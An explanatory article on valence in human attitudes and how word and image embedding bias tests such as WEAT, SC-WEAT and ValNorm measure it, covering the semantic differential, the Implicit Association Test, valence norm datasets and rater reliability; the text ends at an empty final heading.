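# Valence in human attitudes and in tests of bias in word and image embeddings

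## What are valence, embeddings and embedding bias tests?

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. Psychologists use the term for words, images, objects and groups of people. Loyalty has positive valence, vomit has negative valence, and a word such as "chair" is somewhere in between. English-speaking psychologists took the term in the 1930s from translations of Kurt Lewin, who wrote of *Valenz* in German. Psychologists usually measure a word's valence by asking a sample of people to rate it on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The average rating is the word's valence norm.

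Computer scientists also look for valence in systems that process language and images. Such a system represents a word as a list of numbers, and researchers can compute from these numbers alone whether the word is closer to pleasant words or unpleasant ones. They do this with words like "rose" and "cockroach" to check whether the numbers capture anything like human meaning, and with first names common in one ethnic group to test for bias.

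"Bias" has a wide sense in this literature. In the 2017 paper that set the pattern, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan use the word for prior information in general, including the harmless preference for flowers over insects. They call biases "stereotyped" only when they come from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

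### Embeddings, cosines and projections

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) by which a model represents a word, sentence, image or video. Methods for producing word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022), a set of lecture slides from CUHK, discusses the common example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both occur near words like "eye" and "examined".

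GloVe, the method behind the main results of 2017, first counts how often each word occurs within a ten-word window of each other word, in this case across 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. Training then adjusts a vector of 300 numbers for each word until the vectors reproduce the pattern of counts as closely as possible. Each of 2.2 million distinct tokens becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words that appear in similar contexts are close together. Nobody labels "vomit" as unpleasant, but if people mostly write it near words about sickness and disgust, its vector ends up close to the vectors of those words.

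GloVe embeddings are static: each word has one fixed vector. The name "Will" and the verb "Will" at the start of a question therefore share a vector. More recent language models produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding text. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) takes a word's embedding from the values on a layer of the network as it processes a sentence, so the word gets a new vector in every sentence.

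To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divides by the two lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and (1, 0) has length 1. Their dot product is 3, so their cosine is 3/(5 × 1), or 0.6.

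Projection is closely related to cosine similarity. To project a vector onto a direction, one drops a perpendicular from the vector's tip to a line running in that direction and reads off where it lands. For example, the vector (3, 4) lands at 3 on the line through (1, 0). If one first shrinks the vector to length 1, it lands at 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The same method works in 300 dimensions, with more arithmetic. When the line runs from unpleasant to pleasant, it is a valence direction, and the point where a word's vector lands is a valence score for that word.

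### The Implicit Association Test

The bias tests for embeddings are modeled on a reaction-time task for people. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in which a person sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. The person first sorts flower names from insect names, and then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. In the third step the two tasks alternate on the same keys, with, for example, flowers and pleasant words on the left key and insects and unpleasant words on the right. The fourth step swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combines the tasks again, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words. Most people respond more slowly in the fifth step than in the third, and the difference in average response time is the IAT effect.

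Among 32 students at the University of Washington, the effect was about 167 milliseconds for flowers against insects and 186 for musical instruments against weapons. In another experiment, which used first names instead of flowers and insects, 26 White students responded on average 179 milliseconds faster when typically White names shared a key with pleasant words than when typically Black names did. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had reported indifference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of those 19 responded faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

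### From response times to WEAT

Caliskan and her co-authors kept the word lists and replaced response time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares targets with two contrasting sets of attributes. The targets are what the researcher wants to learn about, such as the names of flowers and insects, or the names of two groups. In a test of valence, the attributes are seed words, short lists that define the pleasant and unpleasant ends. The 1998 lists have 25 words for each end, including "loyal", "rainbow" and "caress" for pleasant and "vomit", "filth" and "grief" for unpleasant.

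The basic quantity is the association score of a single word w with attribute sets A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant):

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w is closer, on average, to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows algebraically that the score is a projection. If every vector is scaled to length 1, each cosine is a dot product. The average of the dot products of w with the pleasant words then equals the dot product of w with the average pleasant vector, and the same holds for the unpleasant words. The score s(w, A, B) is therefore the dot product of w with the difference between the two averages. This difference is a valence direction, and the score equals its cosine with w multiplied by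 its length. That length depends on the seed words and the model, so raw scores from two models are not on the same scale.

WEAT compares two equally large sets of targets, X and Y, and expresses the difference as an effect size:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the targets, splits the pool in half in every possible way (or in a large random sample of ways), and recomputes the difference for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose difference exceeds the one between the original target sets. The 2017 paper's text describes this as shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets, and later papers follow the formula.

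The single-category version, SC-WEAT, scores one word by itself:

d(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

Here the spread is calculated over the attribute words, since there is only one target. Caliskan and her co-authors introduced the formula under another name, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. They used male and female words as attributes and found that the scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women working in them. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) replaced the male and female words with pleasant and unpleasant seed words, which is the basis of their ValNorm method. They also added a p-value for the single word, calculated by shuffling the attributes.

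### The results of 2017

The table gives the effect sizes for every comparison of flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and European American and African American names. The last two rows use names from a field experiment in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The embeddings come from GloVe and from word2vec, another method, whose vectors were trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

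| Targets | Seed words per side | IAT (people) | WEAT (GloVe) | WEAT (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names (IAT list) | 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| European American, African American names (résumé list) | 25 | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| European American, African American names (résumé list) | 8 | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |

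All the GloVe results have p-values of 0.001 or less. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, instruments more pleasant than weapons, and European American names more pleasant than African American ones. The IAT had found differences in the same direction in people.

The word2vec results are less consistent. The inoffensive comparisons all hold up, but two of the three name comparisons fall below 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect, although the paper's supplement describes the effects as large. The proposed explanation is that the news corpus is smaller and many of the names are rare in it, which makes their vectors noisy. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiment to separate the effect of rarity from that of the difference between news prose and general web text. Rarity had already affected the GloVe test, where the researchers dropped some African American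 names from the IAT because they occurred too seldom, along with an equal number of European American names picked at random.

Caliskan and her co-authors warn against comparing the effect sizes in the table to conclude that the web is slightly more prejudiced than the students were. The IAT effect size reflects variation among people, but the WEAT effect size, d, does not, because its "subjects" are words. WEAT also divides by the standard deviation of both target sets pooled together, so a wide gap between the sets enlarges the denominator as well as the numerator. Schröder and colleagues prove that this keeps d between −2 and 2. The IAT effect size has no such limit, and Greenwald and colleagues recorded 2.30 in one condition of the flower and instrument experiment.

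### What an effect size leaves out

A small SC-WEAT calculation shows what the division by the standard deviation does. Suppose a word has cosines of 0.40 and 0.30 with two pleasant words, and 0.10 and 0.20 with two unpleasant words. The means are 0.35 and 0.15, so the gap is 0.20. The mean of all four cosines is 0.25, and they deviate from it by 0.15, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.05. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of about 0.112, and d is 0.20/0.112, or about 1.79. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation divides by three instead of four and returns about 1.55, so a published d is hard to check exactly unless the authors say which they used.)

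Suppose that a second word has cosines of 0.265 and 0.255 with the pleasant words, and 0.235 and 0.245 with the unpleasant ones. The gap is 0.02, a tenth of the first word's. But every deviation has shrunk by the same factor, so the standard deviation is about 0.0112 and d is again 1.79. The two words have the same effect size, even though the first is clearly closer to the pleasant words and the second is only slightly closer. This is because d measures how cleanly the pleasant words separate from the unpleasant ones relative to the spread of the cosines, not the absolute size of the gap.

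The p-value does not bring it back. Four attribute words allow only six splits into two pairs, and in both cases the true split is the most extreme of the six, so the permutation test cannot tell the two words apart either. (It could not certify much with six splits anyway. With eight words a side, which Toney-Wails and Caliskan treat as the minimum, there are 12,870.)

Reporting the raw gap alongside d would help within one model, but it is less useful across models because their cosines are on different scales. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 random vectors from each of several models and found an average cosine between them of 0.192 in a version of GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Where almost all pairs of vectors have a cosine near 1, a gap of 0.02 could be substantial. Dividing by the spread is a sensible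 response, but it doesn't solve the problem. When they rescaled the embedding spaces so that the vectors varied equally in all directions, more than 30% of 70 WEAT results changed between significant and non-significant, and effect sizes moved both up and down.

The two-group WEAT also loses information because it reports only the difference between targets. If one group's names average 0.10 on the association score and another's average 0.08, d can be large and positive even though both groups lie on the pleasant side. It can also be zero when individual words have clear associations, as when each group contains one name at 0.10 and one at −0.10. To address this ambiguity, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, report three levels together: the overall comparison, a separate effect size for each target group, and the association of each target group with each attribute set.

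### Attitude tests and stereotype tests

These formulas work equally well with attributes unrelated to pleasantness. Greenwald and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that the IAT measures a stereotype when the targets are male and female names and the pleasant and unpleasant words are replaced with words meaning strong or weak. An attitude test measures whether a group is linked to good or bad, while a stereotype test measures whether it is linked to a particular trait or role. A person can have a warm attitude toward women and still associate them with the home.

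The ten standard WEATs of 2017 include both attitude tests and stereotype tests, but this is hard to see when they are sorted by topic. Ono and colleagues, like many others, sort them this way, with two tests under "valence", three under race, three under gender and one each under health and age. The valence, race and age tests all use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, so six of the ten are attitude tests. The gender tests are stereotype tests, which contrast career with family, or mathematics and science with the arts. The health test is also a stereotype test, because it contrasts temporary with permanent. The GloVe results include an effect size (d) of 1.41 for race and 1.81 for gender and careers. These figures don't show that the embeddings are more biased about gender than about race, because the first concerns liking and the second concerns roles.

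The two kinds are harder to separate in practice than by definition, because words for traits and roles also have valence. For example, "family" is one of the eight family attributes in the gender and career test and one of the 25 pleasant seed words in the flower test.

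## Why is pleasantness treated as a basic dimension of attitudes?

People can rate a word on hundreds of properties, but psychologists treat pleasantness as basic largely because of a rating method called the semantic differential. Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois introduced the method with George Suci in 1952, and the two described it at length with Percy Tannenbaum in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957).

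### The semantic differential

A rater sees a word, such as TREE, printed above a column of scales. Each scale has seven positions between two opposite adjectives, such as good and bad or large and small. The middle position means that neither adjective fits better. The three positions on each side, moving outward, mean "slightly", "quite" and "extremely", so researchers can code each mark as a number from −3 to +3. *Interpersonal Verbs and Interpersonal Behavior* (Osgood, 1968) treats a mark as a kind of sentence. For example, a mark for TORNADOS at the unfair end of the fair–unfair scale means "Tornados are extremely unfair".

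*Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales, producing 100,000 ratings. The next step is to correlate every scale with every other. If people mostly rate the same nouns as clean, kind and pleasant, one underlying dimension can replace all three scales with little loss of information. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding such dimensions, or factors.

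If two scales have equal variance and a positive correlation of r, the best single dimension accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance in the ratings, which is 90% when r is 0.8. With 50 scales, a common procedure is to find the dimension that accounts for the most variance, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Researchers then name each dimension after the scales that correlate most strongly with it.

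Osgood's group kept finding the same three factors in people's ratings. Evaluation covers scales like good–bad, kind–cruel and pleasant–unpleasant. Potency covers strong–weak, hard–soft and big–little, and activity covers active–passive, quick–slow and excitable–calm. Fennell and Baddeley (2013) write in *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* that the three factors together account for about half of the variance in ratings, and that evaluation is the most important. Evaluation is close to what later researchers call valence.

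### The same factors in other languages

These findings might have held only for American students, or only for English, so Osgood organised a much larger study abroad. He described its methods in 1964 and published the full results with William May and Murray Miron in 1975. Heise (2014) describes the steps in *Cultural variations in sentiments*. In each of 21 communities, researchers took 100 concepts that were familiar everywhere, such as mother, danger and thunder, and asked local people which adjectives came to mind. Local people also supplied the adjectives' opposites, which gave 50 scales in their own language. Then 200 teenage boys rated the concepts on these scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

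The analysis pooled all 1,050 scales, 50 from each of 21 communities. Each scale had 100 average ratings, one per concept, so the researchers could correlate scales from two languages without translating the adjectives, by checking whether the same concepts scored high on both. Evaluation, potency and activity appeared again in every community.

This is strong evidence that the three dimensions are not an artefact of English, though the raters were all teenage boys. Averaging ratings also makes the dimensions look more dominant than they are in one person's judgments. Darnell (1964), in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, notes that when Osgood, Ware and Morris replaced individual ratings with averages in a 1961 study, the pattern of factors stayed the same but the factors explained much more of the variance.

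A pleasantness rating for a word describes a particular population, because people who share the dimension can still disagree about where the word falls on it. Osgood's team also collected ratings of 620 concepts, eventually in 30 communities. Most of the project's data disappeared after he fell ill, but Heise had bought a printout of the averages for 17 communities in 1978. For a typical concept, two communities are 1.1 or 1.2 points apart in the space of the three dimensions, slightly more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". For "wine", Germany and Malaysia are 5.0 points apart. Boys in Iran rated God, prayer and king at least 2.5 points higher on evaluation than boys in Yugoslavia did.

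### Why evaluation comes out so large

Osgood himself attributed much of the prominence of evaluation, potency and activity to his method. Hot–cold applies literally to FIRE, but raters must also use it for DEFEAT, where it makes no literal sense. They then rate by feeling, which shifts the scale's meaning toward the closest of the three factors. Hot–cold shifts toward activity, hard–soft toward potency, and sweet–sour toward evaluation. Most pairings of a concept with a scale are non-literal in this way, so the three affective factors become larger and hide other differences in meaning. Osgood acknowledged that the three factors miss a lot, since NURSE and SINCERE have almost the same position on all of them, as do HERO and SUCCESS.

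Jorma Kuusinen, a Finnish visitor to Osgood's centre, found a way to look underneath. He had ratings on about 60 scales, many of them for personality. The first factor was evaluation, with 52% of the variance, and it took in moral, obedient, predictable, honest, clean and rational, all with correlations above 0.9. Kuusinen then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how far two scales agree once their shared relation to a third is taken out:

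partial r(x, y) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²)]

Suppose that "honest" and "rational" correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.9 each with "good". Their partial correlation, controlling for "good", is (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.21, so most of the correlation between them came from their shared correlation with "good". Kuusinen removed evaluation, potency and activity together and reran the factor analysis. Six factors appeared: trustworthiness (19% of the variance in the adjusted data), self-righteousness (19%), rationality (16%), predictability (12%), tolerance (12%) and sociability (8%). "Honest" and "rational", which had been near-synonyms for "good", now belonged to different factors. This is an early example of removing valence from data rather than measuring it.

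Darnell challenged the claim that the three factors are independent, arguing that a scale can change its meaning with the thing rated. For example, a large profit is good, but a large loss is bad. If size and goodness correlate perfectly for profit, and perfectly in the opposite direction for loss, the pooled correlation can be zero, and size will appear unrelated to evaluation in the factor analysis.

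To test this, he asked people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of each of 20 concepts on 75 scales. Earlier analyses had classed 46 of the scales as non-evaluative, but 44 of these reliably separated best from worst for at least one concept. Part of that could be luck, because each scale had 20 chances to succeed. At a 5% threshold, and with independent tests, about 64% of useless scales would pass at least once. But luck does not explain why the scales that separated best from worst most reliably also tended to be the ones people ranked as most important when judging that concept. The objection weakens the case for potency and activity more than the case for evaluation, because evaluation appeared even on scales that the standard analysis had classed as non-evaluative.

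Fennell and Baddeley suggest that people evaluate everything because they may have to choose or avoid almost anything, so a record of past rewards is always useful, whereas a feature such as having wings matters only for some things. For about 1,000 concepts with known evaluation ratings, they counted how often each appeared in blog posts alongside eleven good words, such as "happy" and "friendly", or ten bad ones, such as "cruel" and "miserable". The proportion of these counts that came from good words correlated with the evaluation ratings at 0.57 using one search engine and 0.56 using another.

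The blogs are weak evidence about reward, since the distributional hypothesis alone would predict the same result, and the procedure is similar to WEAT but cruder. A betting experiment tests the causal claim more directly. When researchers artificially attached rewards and punishments to an object, its ratings on the semantic differential shifted.

### Valence and arousal

In the 1970s, Albert Mehrabian and James Russell applied the three factors to emotion, as pleasure, arousal and dominance. Russell's 1980 circumplex model kept the first two. It arranges 28 emotion words and phrases in a circle, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. "Excited" is at the upper right, "relaxed" at the lower right, "gloomy" at the lower left and "afraid" at the upper left. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, so valence alone cannot distinguish them.

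Researchers still dispute whether these dimensions are independent. Dodds and colleagues reanalysed ratings of about 20,000 English words and phrases and found that valence correlated at −0.27 with arousal and 0.49 with dominance, meaning that people tend to rate powerful things as good. When they calculated new, uncorrelated dimensions, the largest, which they call goodness, accounted for 55.6% of the variance. It consists mostly of valence, with a good deal of dominance. The second, aggression, accounted for 35.3%.

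They then rotated these two axes by 45 degrees to get power and danger, which they prefer because these fit how words are distributed in actual texts. In this framework, good things are powerful and safe. Power and danger each account for 45.5% of the variance, but this isn't evidence for them, because rotating two uncorrelated axes by 45 degrees always splits their variance equally. The rotation also reintroduces a correlation, which is about −0.22 when calculated from the published shares of variance. The framework may still describe texts better, but it still includes pleasantness, because goodness is a diagonal between the two new axes.

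### Attitudes as evaluations

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum proposed evaluation as a measure of attitude. Darnell reports that in their data, semantic differential ratings agreed with separate measures of attitude and predicted how undecided voters would vote. Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken later gave social psychology its standard definition of an attitude: a tendency that people express by evaluating something with some degree of favour or disfavour. Beliefs about the thing, feelings toward it and past behaviour can all contribute to the attitude, but under this definition the attitude itself is the overall evaluation, so it consists of valence.

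The definition is more useful if people evaluate objects without being asked to, and experiments that Russell Fazio and colleagues published in 1986 suggest that they do. Participants first judged a list of objects as good or bad, and the researchers selected the ones each person had judged fastest and slowest. In the main task, the name of an object appeared for a fifth of a second, and an adjective such as "delightful" or "awful" followed a tenth of a second later. Participants only had to say whether the adjective was good or bad. They answered faster when the object and the adjective had the same valence, mainly for objects they had judged quickly in the first task.

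Three-tenths of a second is very little time for a deliberate strategy. The effect disappeared when a full second separated the onset of the name from the onset of the adjective, although a deliberate strategy should have worked better with more time. However, the task asked people to evaluate, which may have put them in an evaluating frame of mind. Later experiments in which people only read the adjective aloud gave mixed results. The IAT also asks people to evaluate, so neither method shows that people evaluate everything they come across.

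### One line or two?

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in the 1990s that positive and negative evaluation are separate processes. One can rise as the other falls, but both can also be high together, or one can change while the other stays the same. They therefore rejected the assumption, built into a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, that more of one means less of the other. A person who loves smoking but dreads what it does to the lungs would mark the middle of the scale, as would a person with no feelings about smoking.

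Researchers can separate the two people by asking for positive and negative reactions on separate scales. One common index of ambivalence is

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

where P and N are the strengths of the positive and negative reactions. With P and N both at 4, the index is 4. With both at 0, it is 0, although P − N is zero in each case.

In a well-known study, Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and Cacioppo asked filmgoers about their feelings either before or after they saw *Life Is Beautiful*, a tragicomedy set partly in a concentration camp. Of those asked beforehand, 10% reported feeling both happy and sad, compared with 44% of those asked afterwards.

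Russell and others who defend a single dimension from unpleasant to pleasant argue that people may switch quickly between happiness and sadness and then report both. They add that measurement error and the wording of response options can make opposites look more independent than they are. Neither argument fully explains the smoker, whose mixed attitude lasts for years. But Cacioppo and Berntson themselves accept that behaviour usually has to go one way, since a person cannot approach something and back away from it at once. A single dimension is therefore a fair summary of the overall attitude, though it does not show the separate positive and negative evaluations that produced it.

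The SC-WEAT has the same limitation, because it can give a word that is close to both sets of seed words the same score of zero as a word that is close to neither.

### What valence leaves out of emotion

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they sit close together on Russell's circle, but people usually retreat when afraid and attack when angry. Johnny Fontaine and colleagues (2007) asked students from three language groups to rate 24 emotion words on 144 features, including bodily changes, expressions and urges to act. They needed four dimensions to describe the ratings: evaluation, potency, arousal and unpredictability. Potency helps separate anger from fear. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) distinguished 27 kinds of emotional experience in people's reactions to 2,185 short videos, with gradual transitions between many of the kinds.

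These results are stronger evidence against valence as a full description of emotion than against valence as the leading dimension. In the study by Fontaine and colleagues, evaluation was still the largest of the four dimensions and explained about 35% of the variance. The number of dimensions also depends on how much detail a researcher wants to keep, and 27 categories are compatible with a coarse division into pleasant and unpleasant.

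Valence also differs from motivational intensity, the strength of the urge to approach or avoid something. People like a picture of a cat without wanting to do much about it, whereas a picture of a dessert can make them want the dessert. Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones showed people a film of either cats or desserts and then tested their attention. Attention narrowed after the dessert film but not after the cat film, a difference that a pleasantness rating would not have revealed because both films were pleasant.

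### Stereotypes need more than one dimension

The case against a single dimension is stronger for stereotypes of groups. Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people judge groups on warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions). In their surveys, American respondents often rated groups high on one and low on the other. The researchers also linked each combination to a typical emotion. The last column below adds the single valence score one would expect, assuming for simplicity that warmth and competence count equally.

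| Stereotype | Example from US surveys | Typical emotion | Expected valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people | Admiration | High |
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people | Pity | Middle |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people | Envy | Middle |
| Neither | Homeless people | Contempt | Low |

The two middle rows describe nearly opposite stereotypes with the same expected valence. In practice, warmth usually affects overall liking more than competence does, so elderly people would probably score higher than rich people. But the scores still would not show that one group is seen as helpless and the other as cold.

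Alex Koch and colleagues (2016) objected that Fiske's group had chosen the two dimensions in advance. They asked participants to name groups themselves and judge how similar the groups were, then looked for the dimensions that best explained those judgments. These were agency (status and socioeconomic success) and beliefs (from conservative to progressive). Warmth was not a separate dimension, but participants saw groups near the middle of both dimensions as warmer than those at the extremes.

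This complicates the use of a valence score, because nearly everyone agrees on which ends of warmth and competence are good, but people disagree about whether it is better to be conservative or progressive. The two research groups disagree about which dimensions matter most, but neither reduces stereotypes to good and bad. If a WEAT gives religious conservatives and young artists the same score against pleasant and unpleasant words, the model may represent both groups as equally likeable while linking them to opposite beliefs.

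## How are valence norms collected, and how far do raters agree?

A valence norm is an average rating, so it depends on who the raters were, what question they answered and which words were on their list. Researchers who test embeddings mostly take their norms from four English word lists and one set of images.

### Choosing the words and the question

Psychologists who studied mood and memory in the 1980s needed strongly pleasant and unpleasant words, and existing lists had few. Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986), in *Words high and low in pleasantness*, picked 1,545 words that they expected most people to find pleasant or unpleasant. Groups of about 30 students rated these from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). The researchers kept 129 words that averaged above 4.25 and 145 that averaged below 2.00. They then added 125 nouns from an earlier study, so that raters would not feel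 obliged to call every word pleasant or unpleasant. A new sample of 40 men and 36 women rated the final 399 words. The researchers asked them to go by their own feelings and ignore how people in general would rate each word.

Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) in 1999. Psychology students rated 1,034 words on valence, arousal and dominance by choosing positions along rows of cartoon figures. The valence figures range from frowning to smiling. ANEW became the standard list, but it has too few words for many large studies.

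For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They combined nearly all of ANEW with about 1,000 members of categories such as diseases and occupations, then added frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives that most people know. Each participant quickly rated about 350 words on how they felt while reading them. Ten words ranging from "jail" to "free" came first, to give participants a sense of the range. Among the words not in ANEW, average ratings range from 1.26 for "pedophile" to 8.48 for "happiness".

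The largest list is the NRC VAD lexicon, named after the National Research Council Canada and the dimensions of valence, arousal and dominance. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) introduced the first version, which includes every word from ANEW and from Warriner and colleagues, along with words from sentiment lexicons and Twitter. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries.

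*Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2017) presents OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes gathered from the internet. OASIS is free to download and reuse, whereas copyright restricts the older International Affective Picture System. Researchers now use OASIS to test image models as well as people.

| Dataset | Items | Raters for each item's valence | Format |
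|---|---|---|---|
| Bellezza and colleagues | 399 words | Up to 76 | 1 to 5 |
| ANEW | 1,034 words | About 50 | 1 to 9, with cartoon figures |
| Warriner and colleagues | 13,915 words | Mostly 18 to 30 | 1 to 9 |
| NRC VAD, version 1 | 20,007 words | 6 for each set of four words | Best-worst choice |
| NRC VAD, additions in version 2 | About 35,000 words and phrases | About 8 | −3 to 3 |
| OASIS | 900 images | 822 in total, divided between valence and arousal | 1 to 7 |

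### Best-worst scaling

Numbered scales have known weaknesses. One person's 7 may be another's 8, some people avoid the ends of the scale, and the same person may be inconsistent from one page to the next. For the first version of the lexicon, Mohammad used best-worst scaling instead. A rater sees four words, such as "picnic", "spoon", "traffic" and "funeral", and chooses the most pleasant and the least pleasant. Choosing "picnic" and "funeral" gives the order of every pair except "spoon" and "traffic", which is five of the six possible pairs.

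The score for a word is

score = share of times chosen as most pleasant − share of times chosen as least pleasant

Each word appeared in eight different sets, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgments. If raters put "picnic" first in 30 of 48 judgments and last in 2, its score is 30/48 − 2/48, or about 0.58. Rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, the score becomes 0.79.

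The method removes differences in how people use numbers, but it cannot distinguish a word that nobody picks from one that 20 people put first and 20 put last, since both score 0 before rescaling. Each word also appears in only eight sets, so a neutral word like "spoon" can score higher because it was grouped with words like "funeral", "rash" and "prison". For version 2, Mohammad returned to a numbered scale, so the lexicon now combines scores from two methods.

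### What split-half reliability measures

To check how stable their averages are, researchers randomly split the ratings for each word into two halves, calculate a norm from each half, and correlate the two sets of norms across the whole list. They usually repeat this over many random splits and call the average correlation the split-half reliability. It would be about 0 if raters clicked at random and 1 if their ratings were perfectly consistent. For valence, Warriner and colleagues report 0.914, and Mohammad reports 0.95 for the first NRC list. The figure for the 2025 additions is 0.99.

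A high reliability figure means that a second sample of similar people would produce nearly the same averages, even if the people disagree with one another. If half of a population rates a word 1 and the other half rates it 9, every large sample will average about 5. In the data from Warriner and colleagues, the standard deviation of the ratings for a typical word is 1.68 on a nine-point scale, so two randomly chosen people differ by nearly 2 points on average. In the first NRC list, two raters of the same four words made the same choice only about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Some of these disagreements are harmless, because two of the four words may be about equally pleasant.

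Procedure also affects reliability. For the 2025 additions, raters were told to "Select the options that most English speakers will agree with", the opposite of what Bellezza and colleagues asked for. Mohammad had answered about 2% of the questions in advance. A pop-up corrected raters who got some of these wrong, and all ratings from anyone who got fewer than 80% right were discarded. These steps catch careless clicking, but they also push raters toward a consensus, which probably helps explain how about eight raters per word reached a reliability of 0.99.

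Warriner and colleagues also cleaned their data. They reversed the ratings in 9% of completed lists, assuming that these raters had read the scale backwards, and dropped lists that barely correlated with the average. The assumption is sensible, since few people would rate "jail" as a happy word, but reversing the ratings also raises agreement.

### Agreement between lists and languages

Toney-Wails and Caliskan compared the valence norms from Bellezza and colleagues, ANEW, and Warriner and colleagues for the 381 words on all three lists. Every pair of lists correlated at 0.97 or more, although the ratings came from different decades and partly from different kinds of people. This is strong evidence that American raters order these words similarly by valence.

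But the 381 words are nearly the whole of the 1986 list, whose makers chose most of them for being extreme, and extreme words produce high correlations. If two lists measure the same thing with equal amounts of noise, the expected correlation between them is

r = variance of true valence / (variance of true valence + variance of noise)

With a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 0.2, r is 4/4.2, or 0.95. If the words are closer together in valence and the true variance is only 1, r falls to 1/1.2, or 0.83, even though the raters are just as careful.

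Agreement is lower in the largest comparison, where Mohammad found a correlation of only 0.81 between the first NRC list and the norms from Warriner and colleagues on their 13,915 shared words. Noise cannot explain the whole shortfall, because two lists that measure the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.952 × 0.914), or 0.93. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Warriner and colleagues asked Americans how a word made them feel, while Mohammad asked English speakers around the world which of four words they associated most with happiness, pleasure or positiveness. An embedding could therefore match one list better than the other without being better or worse at representing valence.

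Toney-Wails and Caliskan also correlated valence norms across seven languages. The lowest correlation is 0.83, between Chinese and Turkish, and the highest is 0.96, between Portuguese and Spanish. English correlates at 0.95 with German and 0.91 with Chinese. Among the 143 words present in all seven lists, "terrific", "loyal" and "humor" varied least, and "execution", "party" and "vomit" varied most. Translation may explain some of this, since a translator has to choose whether "execution" means a killing or the carrying out of a plan. The Chinese norms come from only four trained experts, so they are a weak guide to what Chinese speakers in general feel.

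Some multilingual norms contain no new ratings. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad) offers automatic translations into 108 languages, in which each translated word keeps the score of the English original. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used the English and Chinese versions to compare posts on Twitter and Weibo, and presents the identical scores as an advantage because they avoid mismatched scales. However, identical scores also prevent the comparison from detecting when Chinese readers find a word more pleasant than Americans do.

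### Where raters disagree

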